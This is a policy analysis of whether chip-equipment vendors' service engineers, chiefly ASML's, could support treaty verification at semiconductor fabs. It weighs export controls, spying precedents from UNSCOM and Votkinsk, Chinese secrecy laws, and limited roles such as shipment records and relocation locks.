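Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 10% chance that a fab is breaking the treaty. The vendor's engineers would notice a violation 80% of the time, and the vendor would then report it with probability c. Suppose also that the vendor checks carefully before accusing a customer, so it would wrongly accuse a compliant fab only 1% of the time. The inspectorate should then revise its estimate as follows.

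| c | If the vendor reports a violation | If the vendor says all is well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 3.0% |

With c at 0.1, close to the old system in Gujarat, the vendor's assurance barely changes the probability. Its accusation still raises the probability from 10% to 47%, which is easily enough to justify sending an inspector. The inspectorate can therefore act on a vendor's accusations without trusting the vendor much, but it should cut its own visits in response to assurances only if it has strong reasons to think c is high.

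A vendor's accusation is strong evidence only if false accusations are rare. If the vendor wrongly accused 5% of compliant fabs, an accusation at c = 0.1 would raise the probability of a violation to only 15%. Honest mistakes or self-interest could produce that rate. ASML might be too quick to accuse a customer who had started using independent repairers, because it would like to win back that business. A government could also press the vendor to accuse a rival country's fabs. In either case, the accusation no longer goes against the vendor's interest, and the inspectorate should give it less weight.

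The American officials' claims warrant similar skepticism, because their administration had been seeking tighter limits on servicing in China and they risked little by accusing ASML anonymously.

An assurance is worth more if it contains details that someone else can check. ASML's total of 314 machines is hard to check without visiting nearly all of them. A list of serial numbers and addresses would be riskier for ASML to falsify, since a single visit could expose a false entry. ASML said it knew where every machine was, but neither ASML nor the officials have said publicly whether it gave them such a list.

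## Does the vendor's nationality rule it out as a neutral observer?

A vendor's nationality doesn't disqualify its engineers from reporting to an inspectorate, but it makes them least dependable in China, where the treaty's other members would probably want them most. China could reasonably see ASML's engineers as agents of a rival bloc. The American and Dutch governments can also order them to stop work, as American rules did to many toolmakers' staff in 2022. The risk of withdrawal is probably the harder problem, because even if China agreed to tolerate foreign engineers, it couldn't make another government let them stay.

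### The withdrawal of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), a US Commerce Department rule, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also limited what "US persons" could do at Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, even when the equipment involved was not subject to US export controls. The department's guidance, which JD Supra reproduces, lists maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing such equipment among the restricted activities.

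Within about a week, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had responded by pulling, or preparing to pull, employees out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*.

ASML is Dutch, but the US rule affected it through its American staff. EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver* quotes an internal email telling American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States not to service, ship to or support any customer in China, directly or indirectly. The email went further than the rule, because it covered every customer in China while ASML worked out which fabs the rule applied to.

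An inspectorate should expect the same caution in future. A company unsure which fabs a new rule covers will tend to keep its people out of all of them until it knows.

The 2022 rule depended on who the engineer was, so ASML could still send Dutch or Chinese employees. But the Dutch government can also restrict that work. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export some immersion machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i, which makes up most of ASML's immersion fleet in China. The spare parts that engineers need for most of their work on these machines can also require licences, as can the software.

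The Netherlands prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Case-by-case licensing would suit a treaty better than a ban would, since the Dutch government could approve a service visit partly because it helped verification. But a government can also let a licence lapse without announcing any change of policy.

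### What the MATCH Act would stop

The *MATCH Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, would go much further. Its definition of servicing covers any work on equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote", including installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting.

Because the definition covers remote diagnosis, ASML would probably have to stop both sending engineers and using telemetry to support these machines. An inspectorate would then lose its best source of information on how many wafers a Chinese scanner exposes.

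The ban would apply to fabs in China that make advanced chips, and to any facility belonging to certain companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names five of them: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. ASML's engineers could therefore keep visiting a Korean company's fab in China but not SMIC's, even though the treaty's other members would worry far more about SMIC's.

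The US government would first try to persuade allies that make chip equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. If they hadn't done so within 150 days of the bill becoming law, the US would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

Under the bill, Washington would claim authority over Dutch machines because they contain American technology. The bill would cover foreign-made items with any amount of controlled American content, so sending a Dutch engineer in place of an American would no longer help.

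| Rule | What it depends on | Who could still visit Chinese fabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US rule of October 2022 | Whether the engineer or company is a US person | ASML's Dutch and Chinese staff |
| Dutch licensing | The machine, part or software that ASML exports | Engineers whose work has a licence or doesn't need one |
| MATCH Act as introduced | The equipment's American content, and the fab it is in | Engineers at existing foreign-owned fabs, and at fabs the bill doesn't cover |

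The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (wtfvote.us, *MATCH Act*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed from a lawmaker to be added to the annual defence bill.

Faisal adds that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. The change could matter a great deal, but the report comes from a small outlet, and Congress hadn't yet released the text of the defence bill when he wrote. Even under the softer rules, the engineers could stay only as long as the US government allowed it.

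The Dutch object mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that he had raised this with Congress and the US government (Bermingham, *Netherlands protests US proposal to further bar chip giant ASML from China*). In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns on 30 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise disagreement among America's allies.

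ASML also has a large financial stake in servicing. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+.

The Dutch are raising these objections to defend their right to set their own export rules, not because of concerns about verification. Under enough American pressure, they could use that right to end the servicing themselves.

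### What an inspectorate would lose

A servicing ban would remove the vendor's engineers from the Chinese fabs it covered. In the earlier model, this makes little difference if the inspectorate uses engineers' reports to cut its own visits. If engineers report 90% of the violations they notice, losing their reports on the Chinese scanners would lower the saving only from about 17% to about 14%, because most of the saving comes from EUV fabs outside China.

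The loss is larger for an inspectorate that uses the reports to choose which machines to visit. If it could check only 30% of machines in each round, the same engineers would raise its chance of catching a violation on a Chinese immersion scanner from 30% to about 52%, and a ban would return that chance to 30%.

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. IO+ expects the share of usable chips to start falling within 12 to 18 months. If they are right, inspectors would eventually have fewer working machines to check. But scanners in poor condition can still print chips, especially if the fab learns to maintain them, and outsiders would know less about how many were still running.

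Vendor engineers could also be withdrawn when they are most needed, because governments tend to tighten export controls when relations worsen, which is also when each side is most likely to suspect the other of cheating. In 2022 the toolmakers began withdrawing staff within about a week of new controls, but training a new EUV engineer takes close to a year. An inspectorate that had cut its own staff because it relied on ASML's engineers could not train replacements in time.

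### Spying through UNSCOM

The history of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) suggests why China might distrust foreign technicians. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It relied heavily on experts on loan from governments, often for only a few weeks.

The Washington Post reported in January 1999 (in an article reposted by Klevnas) that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. According to Time, inspectors at first carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. Some of this eavesdropping arguably served UNSCOM's mission, because the security forces might have been hiding weapons.

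The American technicians who installed and ran monitoring equipment for UNSCOM are a closer parallel to a service engineer in a fab. They reportedly hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, and the information the antennas gathered had nothing to do with its search for weapons. The White House and State Department declined to comment.

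The Arms Control Association judged at the time that the revelations might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The revelations gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the United States was spying, but they didn't end the inspections on their own. Iraq had broken with UNSCOM in October 1998, and American and British air strikes followed in December, before the reports appeared. Iraq then said it would readmit UNSCOM only under a new leader and structure, and later ruled out inspections of any kind, according to Global Policy Forum.

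In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, according to The Washington Institute. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, partly in response to the spying. Iraq still didn't let them in until November 2002.

ASML engineers would have plenty of opportunity to spy, because they bring in parts and diagnostic equipment and work on machines that hold detailed production data. True or not, the allegation that ASML once offered to inform the US government about its Chinese customers gives China a specific reason to worry. If the inspectorate had formally enlisted ASML's engineers and China caught one of them spying, China could use the case to expel the inspectors as well.

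### Contractors at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's technicians during the Cold War. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which was hard to tell apart from the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live there and check what left through the gate. The Soviets could do the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, the Hercules Corporation.

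Most of the Americans were contractors. Hughes Technical Services supplied up to 23 of the 30 under a $1.8 million contract, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The site commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists came from the US government's On-Site Inspection Agency. The government used contractors because it wanted to keep the new agency small and because monitoring a gate required people and equipment to stay in one place for years. Hughes's staff operated and maintained the equipment, which included infrared sensors to measure vehicles and a large system that could image the inside of a missile's container.

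These contractors were clearly not neutral observers, since Hughes Technical Services was part of an American aircraft company with extensive work for the US Navy and Air Force. The Soviets could tolerate its staff because their inspection rights were narrow and the Soviets had matching rights at Magna, Utah. There, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle leave, but they could inspect only those with cargo larger than a particular rocket motor, and American escorts went everywhere with them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, two principles guided the American side when disputes arose, reciprocal treatment and sticking to the treaty.

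The monitoring at Votkinsk lasted 21 years, the later ones under the START treaty. According to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency fact sheet, agency and contract staff were on duty there 24 hours a day. Russia's monitoring in Utah ended in 2001, so for the last eight years only the Americans had a permanent post. They left in December 2009, when START expired, under an agreement that some Republicans feared would cripple Washington's ability to police Russian compliance (The Washington Times, 2009). Russia was probably harder to persuade to extend the arrangement because it was no longer reciprocal.

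Scott Ritter's career suggests that the rules mattered more than the inspectors' backgrounds. Ritter, a Marine intelligence officer, told Yale Oral History that he had worked on INF inspections from 1988 to 1990 before joining UNSCOM. At UNSCOM, according to Time, he persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply the eavesdropping scanners. Under the INF Treaty, each side had inspectors on the other's territory and a lot to lose from a spying scandal. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it had nothing to withdraw in return.

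Votkinsk is a better argument for hiring contractors as inspectors than for using a fab's own suppliers. Hughes worked for the inspecting government and had no reason to please the Votkinsk plant, whereas ASML earns its money from the fabs its engineers would report on. Hughes's staff also worked mainly at the gate, where they could learn much less about production than someone who repairs the machines.

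### Who can turn an inspector away

A state can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, and paragraph 9 of the model agreement lets it withdraw its consent later. The agency then has to propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's board.

States do use this right. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. The IAEA condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement allowed it. Iran could have objected to inspectors one at a time for years without formally refusing inspections.

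A similar right to reject service engineers would let a state screen out those who would report a violation. Suppose 20 engineers service a fab, and five of them would report one. If the state can reject three engineers and correctly guesses who would report, the share who would report falls from 25% to 12%. The fab's managers see these engineers every day, so their guesses might be quite good.

The fab needs ASML's engineers for repairs, so a state would more likely admit them as technicians and refuse to let them report than reject them altogether. A treaty could prevent this by allowing only a few objections and requiring reasons for each, but states might not accept a weaker veto over a company's staff than they have over IAEA inspectors.

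### If the vendor is Chinese

Service engineers for Chinese-made scanners would work for companies such as SMEE or the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna. No foreign government could order them to leave, and China wouldn't fear that they were spying for a rival. But if the Chinese government organised a violation, the engineers would be reporting on a government with power over their employer and their families.

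The United States would give very little weight to assurances from engineers at SMEE, a Chinese lithography vendor. The MATCH Act lists SMEE among the companies "especially crucial" to China's Military-Civil Fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. An accusation from SMEE's engineers against a Chinese fab would be strong evidence, but an inspectorate could hardly count on receiving one.

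Americans who expect China to accept ASML's engineers as observers almost certainly wouldn't let engineers from China's SMEE work in an Arizona fab and report to an international body, or even work there only to maintain scanners.

China might still have a good reason to accept ASML. ASML's engineers are present day and night only in EUV fabs outside China. If ASML reported on every country in the same way, China could learn more about EUV fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States than Washington would learn about Chinese fabs from a visit to each scanner every six months. China would have to treat ASML's assurances about these customers cautiously, but it has no obvious source of its own inside their fabs.

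### Mixed crews and reciprocal rights

Sending engineers of different nationalities together is one way to reassure both sides. Suppose that, when the Chinese government organises a violation, a Dutch engineer would report it 60% of the time and a Chinese colleague 10% of the time. If they decide independently, at least one of them reports it 64% of the time. The Chinese engineer adds only four percentage points, but can also watch for spying and contradict a false accusation. The main benefit is that China might accept the visit more easily.

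Mixing nationalities offers limited protection, however. UNSCOM drew its experts from many countries, including Russia, and American technicians still hid antennas in its equipment. A mixed crew from ASML would also share one employer and the same commercial reasons to keep quiet.

A servicing ban would stop a mixed crew too, whatever the engineers' nationalities. An inspectorate couldn't use a vendor from a neutral country instead, because the companies that make immersion scanners are Dutch, Japanese or Chinese. It could send an inspector from a country such as Brazil or Switzerland with the crew, but that inspector would need enough training to understand what the engineers were doing, and would use up some of the time the engineers were supposed to save.

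Reciprocal rights seem more promising. As at Votkinsk, each side could hire its own technicians and post equal numbers at the other's fabs. But most of the leading fabs outside China aren't in the United States. China would want access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, whose government it doesn't recognise. This may not rule out reciprocal rights, since the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under an arrangement that involves the United States.

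If the treaty relied on vendors' engineers, the reciprocal promises would also have to cover export controls. Members could agree to let the engineers continue basic maintenance, and to give several months' notice before withdrawing them so that the inspectorate could send its own people. The MATCH Act as introduced makes no exception for verification. It would expire after five years, and Congress could add an exception sooner as part of approving a treaty. But with an exception, the United States would give up a means of slowing China's chip production in return for engineers' reports, and it has less reason to do that if treaty inspectors can enter the same fabs.

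## Why would chipmakers object, and how could they respond?

A chipmaker that accepts treaty inspectors could still object to its own supplier reporting on it. Staff expect inspectors to look for violations, but a service engineer needs them to speak freely in order to fix a machine. If they stopped trusting the engineer, the fab could do more of the maintenance itself, and the inspectorate would lose engineer visits it was counting on.

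### What a vendor knows about its customers

ASML sells EUV scanners to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which compete with one another. To keep the machines working, its staff may handle dose and focus settings, error logs, and counts of exposed wafers, all of which competitors would like to see. A monthly exposure count shows roughly how much a fab is making, and a sudden rise could reveal a new product before its launch. The settings might hint at how the fab printed a difficult layer.

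Neither ASML nor its largest customers appear to publish their service contracts, so the exact confidentiality terms aren't public. ASML has been discreet about its customers, though, and wouldn't comment directly on sales to them when Dutch journalists asked about Chinese buyers with military ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*.

Commercial confidentiality agreements usually let a company disclose what the law requires, often on condition that it warns the other party first. If the Netherlands wrote a treaty's reporting duty into Dutch law, ASML might be able to report without breaking its contracts. But if ASML had to warn the chipmaker first, the fab's managers would know a report was coming and could probably guess which engineer had prompted it.

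Chipmakers already tolerate some disclosure. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* used information from the five leading toolmakers to show that China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue. But a single fab's exposure count is much more sensitive than a national total, and it is also the figure an inspectorate would most want from telemetry.

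### Why repairs need candour

Suppose a scanner starts printing patterns slightly out of place. The engineer will ask when the trouble began, what the machine was doing at the time, and what the fab's staff have already tried. If the engineer also reports to an inspectorate, staff who tried fitting a second-hand part have a reason to leave that out, or to ask a lawyer before answering. Staff at a compliant fab might be just as guarded, because they couldn't be sure what the engineer would find suspicious.

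Guarded answers slow repairs, and ASML puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, an extra half-hour costs the fab €60,000. In the earlier model, engineers who reported 90% of the violations they noticed saved inspection work worth €2.7 million a year at the avoidable rate. A total of 45 such delays a year across the 650 scanners would cost chipmakers the same amount.

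This comparison is rough, since a fab with spare capacity can make up lost time and stopping an older scanner costs less. But the chipmakers would pay for the delays, while the savings would go to the inspectorate.

### The "eyes and ears" controversy

In November 2025 ASML was accused of having once offered to spy on China for the US, an arrangement very similar to using its service engineers to supplement treaty inspectors. The accusation comes from Baazil and Koc (2025), *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The Most Important Machine in the World"), a book by two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* gives a fairly full account.

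In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced DUV machines to China, starting in September and taking full effect in January 2024. According to the book, the two governments also had a gentleman's agreement that ASML would meanwhile ship only a limited number of machines already under contract.

The book alleges that ASML, then led by chief executive Peter Wennink, sold more than that. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, reportedly told Wennink that the company was entering dangerous territory and that the US government wanted it to win back American trust.

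The United States also wanted ASML to stop servicing the machines it had already sold in China. According to the book, Wennink suggested instead that ASML keep servicing them and have its engineers report on developments at its Chinese customers. The line that "ASML could be Washington's eyes and ears in China" comes from an unnamed senior American official, not from anyone at ASML.

ASML rejected the story on 20 November, the day NL Times reported it. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". The company also denied ever knowingly breaking an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. It said it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

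The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than 100 people on background, and that their important revelations always rest on several sources, from more than one side. ASML didn't cooperate with the book, though the two say they spoke to their own sources there.

van der Lugt (2025), in *ASML deserved better*, is more suspicious of the sourcing. A China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, she writes that Koc once told her privately that the US government had deliberately leaked him information for some of his ASML stories. Even if that is right, it doesn't show where the story about Wennink's offer came from.

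The two sides may also be describing the same conversations differently. ASML was openly talking to governments at the time, and Fortune (2023) quotes its promise to keep informing the authorities about the potential impact of the new rules. ASML could naturally have argued that engineers in Chinese fabs help it keep track of its machines, and an American official might have heard that as an offer. This is only a guess, but ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, now makes a similar argument in public. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that he said in November 2026 that maintenance is how the company knows what condition its machines are in. He didn't suggest sharing that knowledge with a government.

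The allegation's effect on ASML is unclear. Digitimes' *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* treated it as a threat to the company's standing as a neutral supplier, but there are no obvious signs of a boycott. China's share of ASML's system sales fell sharply in early 2026, but the company had predicted this in October, before the book came out. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was back up to 23%, according to Huxiu.

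ASML's shares fell in June 2026 over American suspicions about an EUV machine, although nobody had published any evidence. A customer's loss of trust might take longer to show, for instance in which vendor it chooses for its next fab or how much it lets the vendor's engineers see.

Under a treaty, unlike under the alleged offer, China would have agreed to the reports, and they would go to an international body instead of a rival government. But ASML would still have to tell its Chinese customers that its engineers were now reporting on them, after denying that it had ever offered to do this.

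### What Chinese law could do to an engineer

It could be a crime for an engineer in China to tell a treaty inspectorate that a scanner has an unfamiliar part, even though reporting the same thing to ASML's headquarters is an ordinary part of the job. At least four Chinese laws might apply.

| Law | What it could cover | What China would need to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | Passing on documents or data related to national security and interests, even if nobody has classified them | That a treaty report isn't espionage |
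| State secrets law, revised in 2024 | Facts about a fab or its customers that officials have classified | Which facts engineers may report anyway |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval | Whether the inspectorate counts as one, and advance approval if it does |
| Criminal law on commercial secrets, in force since 2021 | Illegally providing trade secrets to anyone overseas | That the law requires the report, which makes it legal |

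China has enforced its secrecy laws against people in ordinary commercial jobs. In 2023 security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connects paying clients with industry insiders, and state television accused foreign clients of using such firms to obtain secrets. In 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage. The authorities have released few details of what he did, so other foreign companies can't easily tell their staff what to avoid.

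China's signature on a treaty would remove some of this risk, but engineers would also need protection in Chinese law. Under the Data Security Law, the authorities handle foreign requests for data in line with treaties that China has joined, so treaty reports may have a legal route. However, if officials had to approve each report, the government would read it before the inspectorate did. To prevent that, China would have to approve whole categories of data in advance, such as serial numbers, service dates and exposure counts.

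Even with a list of reportable categories, an engineer who saw something outside them would have to guess whether reporting it was legal. A narrow list protects engineers better but leaves out the unexpected discoveries that make a human observer useful. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires people and organisations to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so an engineer there might have to tell the government about a report that the treaty treated as confidential.

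Legislation would help least when the government itself was organising the cheating, because officials could still prosecute the engineer on an unrelated charge or stop them from leaving the country.

ASML would face another legal risk. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A treaty report probably wouldn't trigger the penalties by itself, but it could lead the United States to sanction the fab and order ASML to stop servicing it. ASML would then have to break either American law or its Chinese contract because of its own engineer's report. The treaty or a Chinese law could exempt the report, but China is unlikely to exempt compliance with the resulting American sanctions.

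### Ways to keep engineers from seeing much

A fab could limit what service engineers see without refusing them entry. It could escort each engineer, allow access to only one machine at a time, and remove any undeclared part before planned maintenance. Because clean rooms already have strict rules, the inspectorate would find it hard to tell a new precaution from normal practice.

Cutting telemetry would hurt the inspectorate more, since telemetry is the best evidence of how long a scanner runs. Fabs have another reason to be wary of the connection. Baazil and Koc report that ASML employees told Dutch officials they could shut down an EUV machine remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed this. A chipmaker worried about remote shutdown and reports to an inspectorate might keep the data on its own servers and let engineers see only what they need for a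 repair. Repairs would then take longer, because ASML's specialists diagnose many faults remotely. Chinese fabs could also cite the Data Security Law to present cutting the connection as legal compliance.

The fab could also train its own staff to service its machines. ASML already runs courses for customers' engineers, and a company that pays around €350 million for one EUV machine can afford to hire more engineers. ASML's local teams solve about 95% of problems themselves, so a fab whose staff learned to handle most of those could call ASML only for the hardest ones. Training would take time, since ASML's own EUV engineers train for close to a year before they work unsupervised.

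Third parties could supply much of the rest, at least for older machines. Van der Lugt says fabs can often buy parts on the secondary market if ASML withholds them, and that other suppliers exist. Some leading Chinese fabs already have independent engineers install such parts. *ASML总裁急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes Nikon as courting ASML's Chinese customers and competing for business in used machines and refurbished parts. If a treaty required only ASML to report, Nikon could offer to service the same fab without reporting anything. The reporting duty would therefore have to cover every vendor and independent repairer, including small firms that inspectors might not know about.

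In the longer run, a Chinese fab could switch to Chinese scanners. Zhang reports that Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told the Global Times that these should become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Xiang may be optimistic, but if a fab chose its next machines partly to avoid foreign engineers, those engineers would be unable to observe it for many years.

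### How long could a fab manage without ASML?

Fouquet says the machines would keep running without ASML's service. He spoke alongside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the news company Semafor in November 2026, and guaranteed that if ASML left its Chinese customers, someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand. According to 王, he said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, whose machines lost the manufacturer's service while the fabs kept operating normally.

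He was arguing against the MATCH Act's limits on servicing, so he had a reason to make them sound pointless. He also didn't name the peers. Two earlier cases involving American toolmakers had different outcomes. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, was still setting up its first production line when the toolmakers withdrew their engineers in 2018, and it came to a near standstill. YMTC had established production when they began pulling out in 2022, and it kept making chips. Neither case is strong evidence about scanners, since the American companies mostly make other kinds of tools.

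Huxiu is less confident about Chinese fabs, saying they can handle some daily maintenance but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, trace difficult faults, and repair or replace parts. The fabs' own engineers, stocks of spare parts and outside firms could keep some of the scanners running. The work would get harder as the machines aged, and production of advanced chips would suffer first because their layers have to line up most precisely.

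IO+ and FDD Action give only rough forecasts of how quickly this would happen, ranging from about a year to a few years. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, complains that government and media haven't addressed what would happen to the scanners if ASML had to withdraw. Nobody seems to have published operating records from scanners that lost the vendor's support, which would be much better evidence than these forecasts.

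A reasonable guess is that an established fab with parts in stock could run most of its immersion scanners without vendor support for a year or more, with gradually worse results. A fab with EUV scanners would probably get into trouble much sooner, because it relies on ASML staff on site day and night and has no other vendor to turn to. So chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States might have to accept a reporting duty that Chinese ones could partly avoid.

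### When the duty drives engineers away

All these forecasts assume that ASML leaves completely. Under a reporting duty, ASML would still be available for emergencies, so a fab could reduce its dependence gradually and at much less risk. Fouquet compares export controls to leaving someone in a desert, where cutting off their food makes them plant their own garden sooner. A reporting duty might also push fabs toward self-reliance, though less strongly. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) says that Chinese fabs are already speeding up work on their own maintenance systems, and that once they can manage without ASML, a change of policy won't reverse that.

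If fabs' precautions halved engineers' chance of noticing a violation, the savings in inspectors' work would fall by more than half. Even engineers who reported 90% of what they noticed would save only 6% of that work instead of 29%, as with China's rarely visited immersion scanners in the earlier model. Using the reports to decide where to inspect would still catch more violations than inspecting without engineers' help, so some reporting could remain worthwhile even after chipmakers had reacted.

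ASML would have its own reasons to resist. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28% of its revenue, according to Huxiu. If customers did more of that work themselves, ASML would lose income and know less about its machines.

Shutting out the vendor's engineers or cutting off telemetry is strong evidence of a violation only if compliant fabs rarely do it. Suppose 10% of fabs are violating the treaty, and 80% of those cut off their telemetry. If only 5% of compliant fabs do the same, a fab that cuts off its telemetry has a 64% chance of being a violator. But if the reporting duty leads 40% of compliant fabs to cut off theirs to protect trade secrets, that chance falls to 18%, and violators could claim to be protecting trade secrets too.

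## Which limited roles for service engineers could work?

Vendors and their engineers are most useful when the inspectorate doesn't have to trust them much. They can provide shipping records or maintenance dates, or hold a camera while an inspector gives instructions. Requiring engineers to report violations would help less, and deputising them as inspectors probably isn't worth the trouble. The table lists the roles in order, from least to most reliant on engineers.

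| Role | Inspection work it saves | What the inspectorate must authenticate | How someone could defeat it | Objection that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Vendor supplies shipment, relocation and parts records | Compiling and updating the list of machines | Serial numbers and addresses | Buy second-hand or domestic machines | The records show each fab's capacity |
| 2. Vendor supplies telemetry or service logs | Watching scanners between visits | Sensors, cables and software | Feed a sensor false input, or cut the link | Exposure counts are trade secrets |
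| 3. Inspectors visit during planned maintenance | Stopping machines to look inside | Maintenance dates | Remove undeclared parts beforehand | Inspectors see the vendor's designs |
| 4. Engineers fit seals and show serial numbers on camera | Some checks in person | Seals, camera, and that the video is live | Engineer and fab stage the scene | Cameras in the clean room |
| 5. Engineers report defined anomalies | 1% to 29% of machine checks in the earlier model | The reports, by random inspection | Threaten the engineer | Engineers inform on their customers |
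| 6. Engineers act as deputised inspectors | Nearly all visits, in principle | All of the engineers' work | Threaten or reject the engineer | The inspectorate has no independent conclusion |

### Records of where machines go

Inspectors who pick machines at random from a state's declaration cannot pick one that the state left off. The vendor's shipping records could reveal the omission, so they are worth having even though they save few inspector-days.

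Nuclear safeguards already include something similar. The Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement and widens what the state must disclose. According to the IAEA's guidance, a state with such a protocol must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Each report gives the type and quantity of equipment, the export date, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, and that state must do so within 60 days. States also declare how much of certain equipment their factories make, and the IAEA compares that output with the states' own needs and exports.

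A chip treaty could copy this almost directly. The Netherlands and Japan would report each scanner's serial number and address, and the importing state would confirm them. If ASML built 130 immersion scanners in a year and the reports covered 128, inspectors could ask to see the other two.

It is hard to say how well the nuclear version has worked, because the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential. Governments' reports would also omit any sale that an exporter hides from its own government. Scanners should be easier to track than most nuclear equipment, since few companies make them and each machine is large. But a report gives only the intended address at the time of export. Moving an EUV machine requires ASML's staff, so ASML's relocation records would cover later moves, but an immersion scanner might be moved without ASML knowing.

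Chipmakers would dislike handing over a list that shows their capacity. However, governments that license scanner exports already have much of this information.

### Machines that lock when someone moves them

Japanese makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts, track their products more forcefully by fitting relocation detectors. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that Marubeni Citizen fitted them to machines bound for other Asian countries in 2001, and to all its new machines from April 2007. Yamazaki Mazak had started doing the same by that December, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007).

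If someone moves a Mazak machine, it won't run again until the company issues a code. Vernyi reports in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* that the company accepted the risk of losing buyers who worried about resale value.

A notice from Japan's economy ministry (2010) gave exporters a reason to use these locks. Buyers of certain controlled machine tools normally had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. If a machine had a lock, the buyer could move it within the country without consent, as long as its owner and user stayed the same. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the lock would disable the machine if it left its original floor. The manufacturer also kept the password and could release it only with the exporter's agreement.

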